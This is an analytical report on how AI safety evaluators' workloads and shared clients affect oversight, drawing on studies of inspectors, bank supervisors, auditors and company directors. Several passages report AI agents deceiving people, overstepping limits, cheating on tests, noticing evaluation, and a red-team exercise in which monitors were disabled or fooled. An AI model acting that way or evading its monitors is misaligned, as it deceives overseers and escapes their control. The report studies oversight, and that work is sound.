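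An organisation can pool its staff, but this helps much less when crises happen at the same time. Ten of these overseers working as a team for forty clients would have enough spare time for fifteen crises a year. If crises were independent, the team would expect only about four a year and would almost never be overloaded. But if one cause struck all forty clients, the team would still be short by 1,000 hours per person. Crises at AI developers probably fall between these two cases.

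This arithmetic doesn't show whether overloaded people simply work faster or miss something serious. Researchers have measured the effect of overload on professional inspectors.

### Patent examiners approve more when they have less time

The US Patent Office gives examiners a set number of hours for each application, and fewer as they rise through the pay grades. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to study what happens when a reviewer has less time. The allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23.4 at the highest for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and from 19.7 to 10.2 for compound tools, one of the simplest.

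Frakes and Wasserman studied about 9,000 patent examiners and more than a million applications that the patent office settled between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so differences between strict and lenient examiners could not explain the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners do not get easier ones. When promotion cut an examiner's time per application by about half, the share they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, compared with an overall grant rate of 68%. The lower estimate also accounts for the examiner's years of experience.

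Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions that might defeat an application. They made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare because the examiner may have to combine evidence from several documents.

The higher approval rate might be justified if the examiners had been too strict before. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which use similar standards but spend more on each application. After an American examiner was promoted, the inventions they approved were less likely to be approved by the other two offices. This suggests at least some of the extra approvals were wrong.

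Promotion changes how much time examiners have, and at the two highest steps it also lets them sign off on some or all of their work without a senior colleague. But grant rates also rose at the lower steps, where sign-off rights did not change. The first promotion alone raised grant rates by 3.8 percentage points.

The errors lean towards approval because the law requires an examiner to grant an application unless they can give reasons for rejecting it, so anything the examiner has no time to find counts in the applicant's favour. Similarly, an AI developer normally releases a model unless somebody finds a reason to hold it back, and even then outside evaluators cannot order a delay. Unlike a patent examiner, an evaluator can report that it ran out of time and reached no conclusion, but the developer can still release the model.

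### Food inspectors find less on later visits

Inspectors become less thorough even within a single day. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) studied 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses by 86 inspectors in Alaska and one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same business. Inspectors recorded 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and 5.07% fewer when a visit looked likely to run past their usual finishing time.

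Fatigue and a wish to get home are more likely explanations than differences in cleanliness. Ibanez and Toffel checked the businesses' previous inspections and found no meaningful tendency for inspectors to leave the cleaner ones until last. Inspectors also told the researchers that kitchen hygiene often gets worse during the day as staff serve more customers, and the analysis allowed for the time of day.

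These effects are small. Inspectors typically found two or three violations per visit, and one more stop earlier in the day would reduce that number by less than a tenth of a violation. Over thousands of inspections, a regulator would still miss many violations. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that better scheduling could lead inspectors to detect 11% more violations. However, that figure assumes that the effects of a long day disappear and that another effect, which makes inspectors stricter, doubles.

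The previous business an inspector visited also affected the results. For each violation found there, the inspector recorded 1.51% more violations at the next business. Inspectors also became stricter after visiting a business that had got worse, but not noticeably more lenient after one that had improved. Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors miss violations but do not invent them. If so, finding many violations in one kitchen makes the next inspection more accurate.

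The estimates for tiredness have little direct bearing on AI evaluators, who do not visit four laboratories in a day. Carry-over from one visit to the next could matter more. An evaluator who has just found serious weaknesses at one developer may look harder for them at the next, which would be an advantage of having the same evaluator serve both.

### Bank supervisors give less time to smaller banks in a crisis

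The American Federal Reserve's supervisors have much more in common with a shared AI evaluator. Each of the Fed's twelve regional districts has its own supervisory staff, who must divide their time among the banks there. Besides inspecting accounts, they meet managers regularly and assess how well a bank controls its risks, much as METR does at Anthropic.

Simply comparing banks that get a lot of supervision with banks that get little can't show whether extra supervision helps. Supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble, so supervision would appear to cause the trouble. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing banks of similar size, some of which are among the largest in their district and some of which are not. Supervisors pay extra attention to the largest banks in their own district. Liberty Street Economics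 (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, estimated that the five largest get 15 to 50% more hours than similar banks elsewhere.

The banks that received more supervisory attention were safer than similar banks in other districts. Hirtle and colleagues found that their share of troubled loans was roughly 15 to 25% lower. They estimated that a 20% increase in supervisory hours went with a 9 to 10% fall in the volatility of a bank's earnings. The reduction in risk was greater during downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

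The biggest bank in a region may have other advantages, such as loyal customers, and the researchers could not fully rule these out. But both groups of banks faced the same regulations, so the study suggests that supervisors' time has value beyond the rules they enforce.

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2021) is closer to the problem of a shared overseer because it covers how one bank's needs affect the supervision of others. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend examined the hours that Fed supervisors recorded at about 770 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 1998 and 2014. After allowing for a bank's size and condition, they found that it received less attention when other banks in its district needed more. Conditions in other districts made no difference, as one would expect if each district's staff limited the attention its banks could receive.

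Eisenbach and colleagues then estimated the effect of supervisory hours using these changes and two other sources of variation: the extra attention given to a district's largest banks, and a rule that allows supervisors to examine some smaller, healthy banks every two years instead of every year. Doubling the hours at a bank reduced its chance of failing or having one of the two worst supervisory ratings the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For banks that already had one of those ratings, the reduction was 8 percentage points.

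A regional recession could distort the first comparison, because it might both increase the demands of neighbouring banks and weaken the bank in question. The researchers controlled for each bank's latest rating to limit this problem. All three sources of variation gave consistent results.

Eisenbach (2016) reported in an earlier account of the research that when distress in their district left Fed supervisors short of time, they spent less of it on small banks and as much as before on large ones. Company directors similarly favour their most prestigious boards, although the Fed had a better reason, since a large bank's failure can damage the whole economy.

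During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many banks needed supervisors' help at once. The Fed later increased its supervisory staff by about half, but too slowly. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that bank distress would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and its immediate aftermath if the Fed had entered the crisis with as many supervisors as it had in 2014.

Even with a larger staff, supervisors spent over 20% fewer hours on banks with less than $10 billion in assets after 2008, after adjusting for the banks' size and risk, while hours at larger banks rose sharply. This shift increased risk at small banks more than it reduced risk at large ones, so the average bank became riskier. Whether it was a bad decision depends on how much worse the failure of a large bank would have been than the failure of a small one.

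An AI evaluator that followed the same pattern would protect its work at OpenAI and Anthropic and cut back at smaller developers. That makes sense if the largest developers have the most dangerous models, but less so if a smaller company has similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. Fed supervisors gave the riskiest banks more than three times as many hours as the safest ones, but still fewer than the estimates suggested would minimise distress. They may have worried too much about safe banks or underestimated the danger at risky ones.

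### When supervisors almost disappear

In 1983, the regional body that supervised savings banks in five American states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Most of those who remained were clerks or junior assistants, and only two supervisors worked in the field. The two had to cover almost 500 savings banks, whereas in later years a supervisor normally covered no more than three.

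Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move to Dallas to study what banks do when supervision nearly stops. Officials had chosen Dallas mainly for its transport links, so the loss of staff was not a response to the banks' condition. Federally chartered savings banks in other regions followed the same rules, so they could serve as a comparison.

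Savings banks in the affected region quickly took more risks. In a 2017 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that risky property investments, which started at about 7.5% of the region's savings bank assets, rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than they did elsewhere. By the end of 1985 the difference was over 7 points, and in a 2018 version their main estimate was about 7 points. Savings banks had so little capital that modest losses on the extra loans could have made many of them insolvent.

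In early 1986, ten other regions offered a total of 250 staff for a six-week round of examinations, and the additional risk-taking stopped. Commercial banks in the same area, which had a different supervisor, had shown no similar pattern, so a weak local economy is an unlikely explanation. The weak supervision also led to more failures, which cost more because supervisors took longer to close insolvent banks.

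Unlike the patent and food studies, this one shows that those under inspection changed their behaviour. The banks used the absence of supervisors to do things they might not otherwise have done. An AI developer that knew its evaluator was busy elsewhere could do the same, for instance by giving an untested model more freedom inside the company. But developers have less to fear from an evaluator whose main power is publicity than savings banks had from supervisors, who could demand corrections.

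The loss of staff in 1983 was also extreme. Moving from one client to three or four would reduce an evaluator's attention far less, and might not reduce it at all if the evaluator hires more people. The studies of inspectors all measure the effect of time rather than the effect of having several clients in itself.

### Short testing times in 2026

AI evaluators were short of time in 2026, but often for reasons unrelated to the number of developers they served. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said in July that they had far less time to study models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. Testing groups also often had to share a single connection to the model. The developer limited how many requests the connection would accept, so the groups could not run large or thorough tests before the deadline.

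An evaluator with only one client would face the same limits. If METR worked only with Anthropic, Anthropic could still allow it only five days. More staff would not help much either, because they would all have to use the same connection. Sharing a connection is a problem that arises when one developer has many evaluators, not when one evaluator has many developers.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing times, restricted access and expensive tests all seemed to result from the system being voluntary. Companies choose whether to let evaluators see unreleased models, Chan said, so "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that insisted on another two weeks of testing could lose its access altogether. This plausibly explains why evaluators accept poor terms, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the cost of tests, which also depends on what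 the tests involve.

Those costs are rising because models do so well on the older tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which a model must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said the company would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw. At that price, a test with twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

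An evaluator can use an expensive test on several developers' models, so serving more developers reduces each one's share of the cost of creating it. Running a large test is a separate expense because it uses a lot of computing power. METR receives free model access and tokens from developers it has worked with, tokens being the units of text that companies use to measure model use. METR could therefore run short of computing power because of a developer's decision as well as its own budget.

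Chan also said that models increasingly cheat on tests and notice when someone is testing them. Evaluators then have to check whether a good result is genuine, which adds staff time for every model. In the illustrative example, the overseer's four clients needed 300 hours each. If harder testing raised that to 450, routine work would use all 1,800 of the overseer's hours and leave none for a crisis.

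### Whether evaluators have enough staff

The number of clients matters when the evaluator itself is short of staff. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. Apollo's six assessors at OpenAI would work about 3,800 hours over four months if they did nothing else. In Eisenbach and colleagues' data, Fed supervisors spent about 1,500 hours a year on the average bank and about three times as many on a large one.

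By that standard, the biggest AI assessments of 2026 were not thinly staffed. The comparison is rough because METR's assessment addressed a narrower set of questions than a bank supervisor's work over a year, and nobody knows how many hours of scrutiny a frontier developer needs. Small teams can also achieve a lot. In the spring exercise at Anthropic, one METR staff member found several new vulnerabilities in the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents.

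Giving every developer this level of attention would be much harder. Apollo has assigned six people to OpenAI. If METR assigned six full-time staff to each of the five developers it has worked with, it would need thirty, and they would have no time left to build new tests or work with governments. METR's staff also have commitments beyond developers, since it belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety and to California's cybersecurity task force.

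METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how, in the first half of the year, the organisation hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes and gave full-time jobs to some of its contractors. But good evaluators are scarce. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), AI companies and safety officials describe the research community as small and close-knit. Curi also mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left to join METR. Such a move adds to outside oversight but takes an expert away from the developer, which may matter if that person was working on safety there.

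Other companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, also evaluate AI systems. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations focus only on performance and leave out important questions, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. More firms could therefore increase testing capacity but provide little of the testing that safety oversight needs.

Government testers such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute may find it harder than METR to expand quickly because they depend on public budgets. The Fed's experience after 2008 suggests that a public body can increase its staff by half, but too late to help with the emergency that prompted the hiring.

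### How limited access can overload an evaluator

A developer's deadline can also leave an evaluator short of staff. Suppose a model needs 300 hours of testing. Two people can do this in four weeks, but if the developer allows only five working days, the evaluator needs eight. If a second developer asks for the same test in the same week, the evaluator needs fifteen people for both. An evaluator with one client would avoid that clash, but it would still need eight people for a week and might have little for them to do afterwards.

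Longer access would therefore reduce the harm from sharing evaluators. Release dates are usually hard to move, but an evaluator with a month for each job can arrange its work around them. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, has argued that release is no longer the important moment for preventing harm, because a model with bad aims could already cause damage during training or internal tests. Starting evaluations earlier would also give evaluators more time to finish.

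The embedded assessments that began in autumn 2026 give some evaluators weeks or months inside a developer. They partly solve the problem of short testing times, but they need far more staff. As developers give evaluators more access, the evaluators' own capacity becomes the more important limit, and the number of clients they serve matters more than it did when every test lasted a few days.

A long assignment also makes it harder to respond to an emergency elsewhere. METR did urgent work at OpenAI, investigating its Hugging Face incident, in the same summer that it began a major assessment of Anthropic. Only staff time records could show whether the investigation took people from the assessment. Economists could study Fed supervisors in such detail because the supervisors reported their hours at each bank every week.

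Evaluators can also protect the quality of their work by turning down new clients, which Fed supervisors cannot do. METR could keep its team at Anthropic at full strength by declining to examine a smaller developer. Its published assessments would then be as thorough as before, but none would cover the smaller developer.

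## When serving several organisations improves an overseer

An evaluator that turned down clients to protect its time would also lose the chance to learn from them. Someone who has inspected one AI developer has a better idea of what to ask at the next, and may notice a danger that staff there have come to see as normal. Most research on overstretched inspectors measures the harm from lost time but not this benefit, although the food inspectors did find more violations after visiting a dirty kitchen.

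### When a busy director helps

The economists Alexander Ljungqvist and Konrad Raff built a model of busy directors that includes both effects, and summarised it for ECGI, a corporate governance research institute. The model also allows the director's colleagues to work harder or less hard when the director's effort changes.

In a simplified version, companies A and B share one director, who chooses how much effort to put into monitoring each company, *a* at A and *b* at B. The other directors at B choose their combined effort, *c*. Each of them weighs the benefit of better monitoring against the time they spend on it, and takes account of what the others do.

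Suppose an investigation at A forces the shared director to raise *a*. This changes *k*, the burden on the director of one more hour of work at B. If the director is just more tired, *k* rises, and the synergy between the two jobs is negative. If the work at A has taught the director something that makes B easier to monitor, *k* falls, and the synergy is positive. The director works at B until the burden of another hour outweighs its benefit. So, leaving colleagues aside, *b* falls when ∂*k*/∂*a* > 0 and rises when ∂*k*/∂*a* < 0.

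The other directors at B then adjust their own effort. Let *r* be the change in their combined effort for each extra hour the shared director works there. If *r* is positive, economists call the directors' efforts strategic complements, because more work by one encourages the rest to work more. This could happen on a safety committee if one member reads the test results closely and raises questions that the others can pursue. If *r* is negative, the efforts are strategic substitutes, because directors do less checking when someone else does more.

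If an hour is worth the same whoever works it, total monitoring at B is *M* = *b* + *c*. Once everyone has adjusted, it changes by

Δ*M* = (1 + *r*) × Δ*b*

This gives four cases.

| Effect of extra work at A | Colleagues reinforce the change or only partly offset it (*r* > −1) | Colleagues more than offset the change (*r* < −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared director does more at B (Δ*b* > 0) | B gains | B loses |
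| Shared director does less at B (Δ*b* < 0) | B loses | B gains |

For example, suppose the shared director works ten fewer hours at B. If *r* is 0.5, the colleagues also cut five hours, and B loses fifteen in total. If *r* is −0.5, they work five extra hours, and B loses only five. If *r* is −1.5, they work fifteen extra hours, and B gains five. A distracted director can therefore leave a company better monitored, but only if the colleagues add more hours than the director cut.

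Ljungqvist and Raff tested the model on a large sample of companies listed in the United States. They identified outside events that made a director busier on one board and examined how monitoring changed on the director's other boards. They estimated whether synergies between the companies were likely to be positive or negative. As the model predicts, directors monitored the other companies less when synergies were negative and more when they were positive.

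The other directors usually adjusted their effort in the same direction as the shared director, which made both the harm and the benefit larger. At a company in crisis, however, they worked harder when the shared director did less. Ljungqvist and Raff suggest that poor monitoring hurts directors more in a crisis, so they have a stronger reason to make up for an absent colleague. Share prices at the second company also moved as the model implied.

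These results may help explain why other studies find only a modest average effect, since an average combines companies that lose from sharing a director with companies that gain. They also suggest that two AI developers would be among the better organisations to share an overseer, because much of what someone learns at one applies at the other. The earlier finding that companies gained more when their director lost a board seat in a different industry is consistent with this. But listed companies rarely share directors with others in their own industry, so there is little direct evidence about rivals.

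The model's second element is less encouraging for AI evaluators. Directors of the same company can usually read the same papers and question the same executives, so one can take over from another. OpenAI's evaluators each have access for a separate task. If an emergency at Anthropic distracted METR from its work on OpenAI's training run, Apollo or Transluce could take over only if OpenAI gave them more access. Members of OpenAI's safety committee could take over from one another more freely, but those without a technical background might struggle to replace a member who has one.

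### The chance of seeing a warning sign

An overseer with several clients sees more cases, which matters most for rare events. Suppose a warning sign, such as an AI agent switching off the software that monitors it, has a 10% chance of appearing at any one developer in a given year. The chance that it appears at none of four developers is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so an overseer of all four has a 34% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 10% for an overseer of one.

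Each additional client raises the chance of seeing the sign by a little less than the one before. The second raises it by 9 percentage points, the fourth by about 7 and the tenth by about 4. In the earlier example of an overseer with 1,800 hours a year, a fifth client would raise that chance from 34% to 41%, but would also raise the chance of overload from 5% to 41%. That overseer should probably stop at four, even though most of the overloads would be small.

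The 34% figure depends on three assumptions, one of which is that signs appear independently at each developer. If a single cause always produced the sign at all four developers or at none, the overseer of four would see it no more often than the overseer of one. If there were instead a 5% chance of a cause that produced the sign at all four, plus enough separate risk at each developer to keep its total at 10%, the overseer of four would have about a 23% chance of seeing the sign.

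This creates a tension, because a lesson from one developer is most useful at another when their problems are alike. Ideally, the developers would be similar enough to face the same danger, but at different times, for instance because one trained a more capable model six months before the rest. A shared overseer could then warn the others.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer recognises the sign on seeing it, which is less likely for someone short of time. An overseer of four developers who recognised only 26% of the signs would still be as likely to notice at least one as a fully attentive overseer of a single developer. But the developer where the sign appeared would be much worse off, because its overseer would miss the sign about three times out of four. A shared overseer can therefore know more about the industry while protecting each developer less well.

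Lastly, the overseer must be able to use the discovery at the other three developers, which confidentiality agreements may prevent. If it can't, having more clients adds to its knowledge without making those developers safer.

### What auditors gain from having several clients

Company auditing is a good test of whether learning outweighs overload, because auditors routinely serve many similar clients. In some countries the audit partner, the senior accountant responsible for an audit, signs the published report by name, so researchers can count how many listed companies each partner audits.

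Most of these studies measure audit quality by "abnormal accruals". Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash it took in, and they are abnormal when the company's circumstances do not explain them. Large abnormal accruals suggest that managers adjusted the figures and the auditor let them. The measure is imperfect, since an unusual but honest business can also have them.

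Johnstone, Ittonen and Myllymäki found evidence in Finland that audit partners learn from having several clients. They studied listed companies audited by the Big 4, the world's four largest accounting networks. Companies had smaller abnormal accruals when their audit partner had more listed clients, and partners with three to six accounted for the result. Having several listed clients mattered more for partners with less general experience, as one would expect if partners were learning from the extra clients.

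Johnstone and colleagues offer other explanations besides learning. A partner with several listed clients may also be more aware of the damage a scandal would do, and can resist pressure from any one client because losing it would matter less. The last point could apply to AI evaluators too. An evaluator with five developers as clients has less to lose by offending one of them than an evaluator with a single client does.

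The Finnish study is small, with 420 observations. In 16% of them, two partners signed the audit report, and the researchers counted the clients of the more specialised partner. When they counted the other partner's clients instead, most of the results were no longer statistically significant. They argue that the more specialised partner should matter most, which is reasonable, but a result that depends on this choice needs confirmation in other studies.

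An AI evaluator's experience is also closer to an auditor's experience of a particular industry than to experience of listed companies. The Finnish sample had too few partners with several listed clients in one industry to draw much of a conclusion about industry experience. Jenni Jääskö's doctoral dissertation, described in the University of Oulu's *Audit partners' client portfolios and audit quality*, found that both specialising in an industry and having varied clients can improve audits.

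Those two findings are compatible. An auditor who has seen many banks knows what a normal loan book looks like, while one who has also audited retailers may notice a trick that bankers have not tried. METR has the first kind of experience, with frontier developers. Accenture, as a consulting firm, is more likely to have experience across industries.

### Why studies of busy audit partners disagree

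Other studies have found that a long client list makes audits worse. *Auditor-in-Charge Characteristics and Going-concern Reporting* (Sundgren and Svanström, 2014) examined whether auditors of Swedish companies that went bankrupt had warned beforehand that the company might not survive, a warning called a going-concern opinion. Auditors with more clients were less likely to have given one. Whether the auditor gave this warning is a better measure of oversight than abnormal accruals, because the danger was real and the auditor either reported it or did not.

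Gul, Ma and Lai (2017), in *Busy auditors, partner-client tenure, and audit quality*, also found that audit partners with more listed clients delivered lower-quality audits of Chinese listed companies between 2000 and 2009, particularly when they had not worked with the client for long. A partner who already knows a company can apparently audit it well enough in less time.

But Goodwin and Wu (2016), in *What is the Relationship Between Audit Partner Busyness and Audit Quality?*, found no reliable link between a partner's number of clients and audit quality in Australian data from 1999 to 2010. They argue that there should normally be none, because partners choose how many clients to take. A fast partner with good staff may take ten clients, while a slower partner takes four. If both take only as many as they can handle, their audits will be equally good, and comparing them will show no effect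 of client numbers. Audit quality could still fall if either partner were suddenly given three more clients.

Accounting scandals disrupted the Australian audit market between 2002 and 2004. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, stricter rules followed, and audit partners suddenly had more work than they had planned for. Goodwin and Wu found that busier partners in those years were less likely to issue a first going-concern warning to a client. This agrees with the research on distracted directors, where sudden changes in workload gave the clearest evidence of harm.

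The explanation shows persuasively why simple comparisons can mislead, but not that partners choose the number of clients that is best for the public. A partner might accept a slightly higher risk of missing a fraud in return for another client's fees. If every partner did this, busy and less busy partners would still perform equally well, but all of them would have too many clients. The Australian evidence is also mixed. *The dual impact of audit partner busyness and boardroom gender diversity* (2025) covered the country's listed companies from 2005 to 2014, after the disruption, and linked busy partners to lower audit quality.

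Embedded assessments have started so suddenly that evaluators have had little time to learn how many they can handle. In this respect, AI evaluation in late 2026 looks more like Australian auditing in 2002 than in a normal year. Even if Goodwin and Wu are right about settled markets, that offers little reassurance about AI evaluation now.

### Staff and familiarity matter more than the number of clients

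Suzuki and Takada (2024), in *Audit quality and engagement partner busyness*, offer another reason for the mixed results: a client's effect on a partner's other work depends on how much help the partner has. They used 57,513 observations of Japanese listed companies from 2004 to 2021. For each company, they measured the lead partner's workload by the fees from that partner's other listed clients, since larger fees usually mean more work. Companies with busier partners had larger abnormal accruals on average.

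Japanese audit reports also name the vice-partners who assist the lead partner, so Suzuki and Takada could separate well-staffed audits from thinly staffed ones. A lead partner's work for other clients reduced the quality of a company's audit if those clients had one vice-partner or none, but made no significant difference if they had at least two. Work for clients the audit firm had served for less than three years also reduced quality, while work for longer-standing clients made no significant difference. The harm was greatest when the other clients were new and their audits thinly staffed.

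In AI evaluation, thin staffing at one developer can therefore reduce the quality of work at another. Suppose METR sent two junior researchers to a developer it had never worked with. Its senior staff would have to help them, which would take some time away from their work with Anthropic or OpenAI. Sending an experienced leader with the team would protect both METR's existing clients and the new one.

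American evidence also suggests that new clients are the main burden. A doctoral thesis, *Effects of new clients on the audit quality*, used forms that audit firms filed with the American audit regulator between 2017 and 2021. When a partner took on a new client, audit quality fell at the partner's existing clients. The effect came mainly from clients that were new to the whole audit firm. When a client only changed partners within the firm, the rest of the team already knew the company and could help the new partner. The harm was also smaller where the local office specialised in the new client's industry.

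The thesis found that this effect was separate from the partner's total number of clients. Jääskö likewise concluded that large and new clients create the most work, while small, familiar ones need much less. By this reasoning, serving Anthropic and OpenAI for years could strain METR less than taking on two unfamiliar developers at once.

It is less clear which audit firms manage the problem well. In Japan, when audit partners had badly supported work for other clients, only clients of firms outside the Big 4 suffered, perhaps because large firms allocate their staff better. But Jääskö found the damage especially noticeable when Big 4 firms audited small companies. Both findings could be right if large firms have enough staff but give small clients low priority, much as Fed supervisors did when they were short of time.

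Together, the audit studies suggest that an overseer can benefit from having a few similar clients, but that adding new ones quickly or without senior staff does harm. They don't support a fixed limit on the number of clients. The Finnish range of three to six can't be applied to METR, because an audit partner has a mature set of rules and the support of a large firm, while AI evaluators are still inventing their methods.

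### What METR learned from four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the clearest example of what a shared AI evaluator can do. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, the four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models inside the company. METR then examined what the companies' AI agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether existing safeguards would stop them.

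To answer the second question, METR used public incidents, incidents the companies had reported to it privately, and cases of agents cheating on its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and by what the agent had done to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

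Finding no such cases at four companies is more informative than finding none at one. Suppose agents did have this tendency, and each company had an independent 10% chance of catching an example. One company would have nothing to report 90% of the time, and all four would have nothing 66% of the time. Finding nothing at all four is therefore only weak evidence against the tendency, and it is weaker still if the companies monitor their agents in similar ways, because all four could miss the same behaviour.

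Some of METR's other findings depended on seeing several companies. It found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, a judgement that is hard to make from inside a single developer. It also used design information about each company's most capable model to establish that none could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. This matters for safety because monitors can read written reasoning. If only one company had shared its design, METR could not have ruled out that a rival's model reasoned in a way no monitor could see.

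METR says the breadth of the analysis and the depth of its access let it set limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It is hard to tell how much each contributed. Four separate evaluators with the same access might have learned much of this too, if they had used comparable methods and shared their results. Having one evaluator made the comparison easier, but the access probably mattered more, because METR had worked with several developers for years without being able to reach such conclusions.

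METR also thinks that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is a more promising way to judge the risk from misaligned AI than assessing each model at its public release. Regular assessments would suit a shared evaluator, because it could find a weakness at one developer and make checking for it standard at all of them in the next round.

METR's tests of monitoring systems may be an early example. In the spring exercise at Anthropic, METR's researcher took the place of an AI agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning the monitors can read, would find the same attacks very hard.

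The later exercise at OpenAI shows that the kind of test carried over from Anthropic. Showing that the findings did too would require tracing a particular attack on OpenAI's monitors to something the researcher had discovered at Anthropic.

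## How shared directors and advisers carry practices between firms

For more than thirty years, economists and sociologists have studied how practices spread between companies that share a director, a process they call diffusion. They look for a practice that appears at one company and later at another with the same director. Shared directors seem to help spread takeover defences, changes in how companies inform investors, and accounting fraud.

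Suppose a director sits on the boards of companies A and B, and learns that A uses an aggressive accounting method to make its profits look higher. The director sees that investors are pleased and the auditors do not object, and comes to regard the method as normal. When managers at B suggest something similar, the director supports it or stays silent. B's other directors find it easier to agree because a respectable company already does it and a colleague has seen it work.

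An overseer can spread a practice without recommending it. For example, an overseer who has seen one AI developer skip a safety test without consequences may not object when another developer does the same.

### Takeover defences and acquisitions

In the best-known study, Gerald Davis examined how the "poison pill" spread among America's 500 largest companies in the 1980s. This defence makes a hostile takeover extremely expensive, usually by letting existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply. Chu and Davis (2016) recount in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* that sharing a director with one earlier adopter raised a company's rate of adoption by about 60%. Three such links more than doubled the rate, and six raised it to a peak of about two and a half times the rate for companies with none.

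Haunschild (1993), in *Interorganizational Imitation*, studied acquisitions using data on 327 firms from 1981 to 1990. Haunschild found that companies made more acquisitions when their managers sat on the boards of other companies that were making acquisitions.

Shared directors matter less when managers can learn from other sources, though not always. *When Do Interlocks Matter?* tested three other sources of information about acquisitions. Two weakened the influence of shared directors and one strengthened it. One of the two that weakened it was a chief executive's membership of the Business Roundtable, an association of business leaders. Companies also learned more from similar companies than from dissimilar ones. AI developers are very similar, which should make a shared overseer influential. But they also hire each other's staff, and their researchers read each other's papers, so they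 have many other ways to learn.

Directors can pass on a habit of copying competitors as well as particular policies. *Second-Order Imitation* used company records and surveys from a large sample of the biggest American companies. It found that a company tended to imitate its competitors' strategies, acquisitions and pay if it had board links to firms in other industries that imitated their own competitors' strategies. Similarly, an overseer who encourages AI developers to compare themselves with rivals could make their practices more alike without promoting any particular practice.

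People with many seats have a disproportionate effect, because someone on *n* boards connects *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of companies. Two seats create one link and five create ten. Vernon Jordan, who held nine seats for much of the 1980s and 1990s, created 36 links. American companies later became less willing to appoint such directors. In 1974 more than 90 people served on at least five major boards, but by 2012 only one person served on five boards in the S&P 500.

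Chu and Davis simulated the spread of the poison pill on the board networks of 1982 and 2010, using the original poison-pill estimates. Halfway through the five simulated years, two-thirds of the companies adopting the pill on the 1982 network had links to at least three earlier adopters, compared with only a quarter on the 2010 network. Chu and Davis concluded that if new practices still spread quickly, they must do so mainly by other means.

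AI developers share even fewer directors. But METR's work with five developers connects ten pairs of them, as many as a director on all five boards would.

### Secret practices give a clearer test

Poison pills were public, so any company could have copied one after reading about it, but backdating stock options was secret. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a price the company usually fixes on the day it grants the option. Some companies pretended to have granted options on an earlier day, when the shares were cheaper, which gave the executive an immediate and undisclosed gain.

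Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009), in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, found that a company was more likely to start backdating stock options if one of its directors also sat on the board of a company that had already done it. The link raised the chance by about a third of the sample's average, so if the average were 9%, it would add about 3 percentage points.

Companies were also more likely to start backdating options when their directors received options at the same time, which suggests that self-interest played a part. Bizjak and colleagues found little evidence that standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, made a systematic difference. Companies that had the same auditor as a backdating company, or were in the same area, also tended to start backdating, so the practice probably did not spread only through directors.

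Law firms may have been another route for backdating to spread. *How Do Accounting Practices Spread?* examined companies that later had to correct their accounts because of backdating. The odds that a company backdated were 53 to 88% higher if its law firm had another client that did so, even after accounting for shared directors and location. The researchers attribute this to executives becoming desensitised when they learned from their lawyers that other companies were backdating. An AI evaluator is more like a law firm than a director, because it sees the private practices of several clients but has no vote at any of them.

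Ertimur and Maber (2012), in *Reputation Penalties for Poor Monitoring of Executive Pay*, found that directors who sat on the pay committees of companies involved in backdating lost shareholder votes, and often their seats, at those companies. They suffered no similar penalty at other companies that had not backdated, even though those companies had some reason to worry that the directors had come to accept such practices.

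The most detailed evidence concerns manipulated accounts. Chiu, Teoh and Tian (2010), in *Board Interlocks and Earnings Management Contagion*, identified 118 cases from 1997 to 2001 in which American companies began reporting profits that they later had to correct, and compared them with about 8,000 yearly observations of companies that did not. After adjusting for size, performance and other differences, they estimated that a company's chance of starting to misreport profits in a given year rose from 0.98% to 1.96% if it shared a director with a company that had started in the same year or the previous two.

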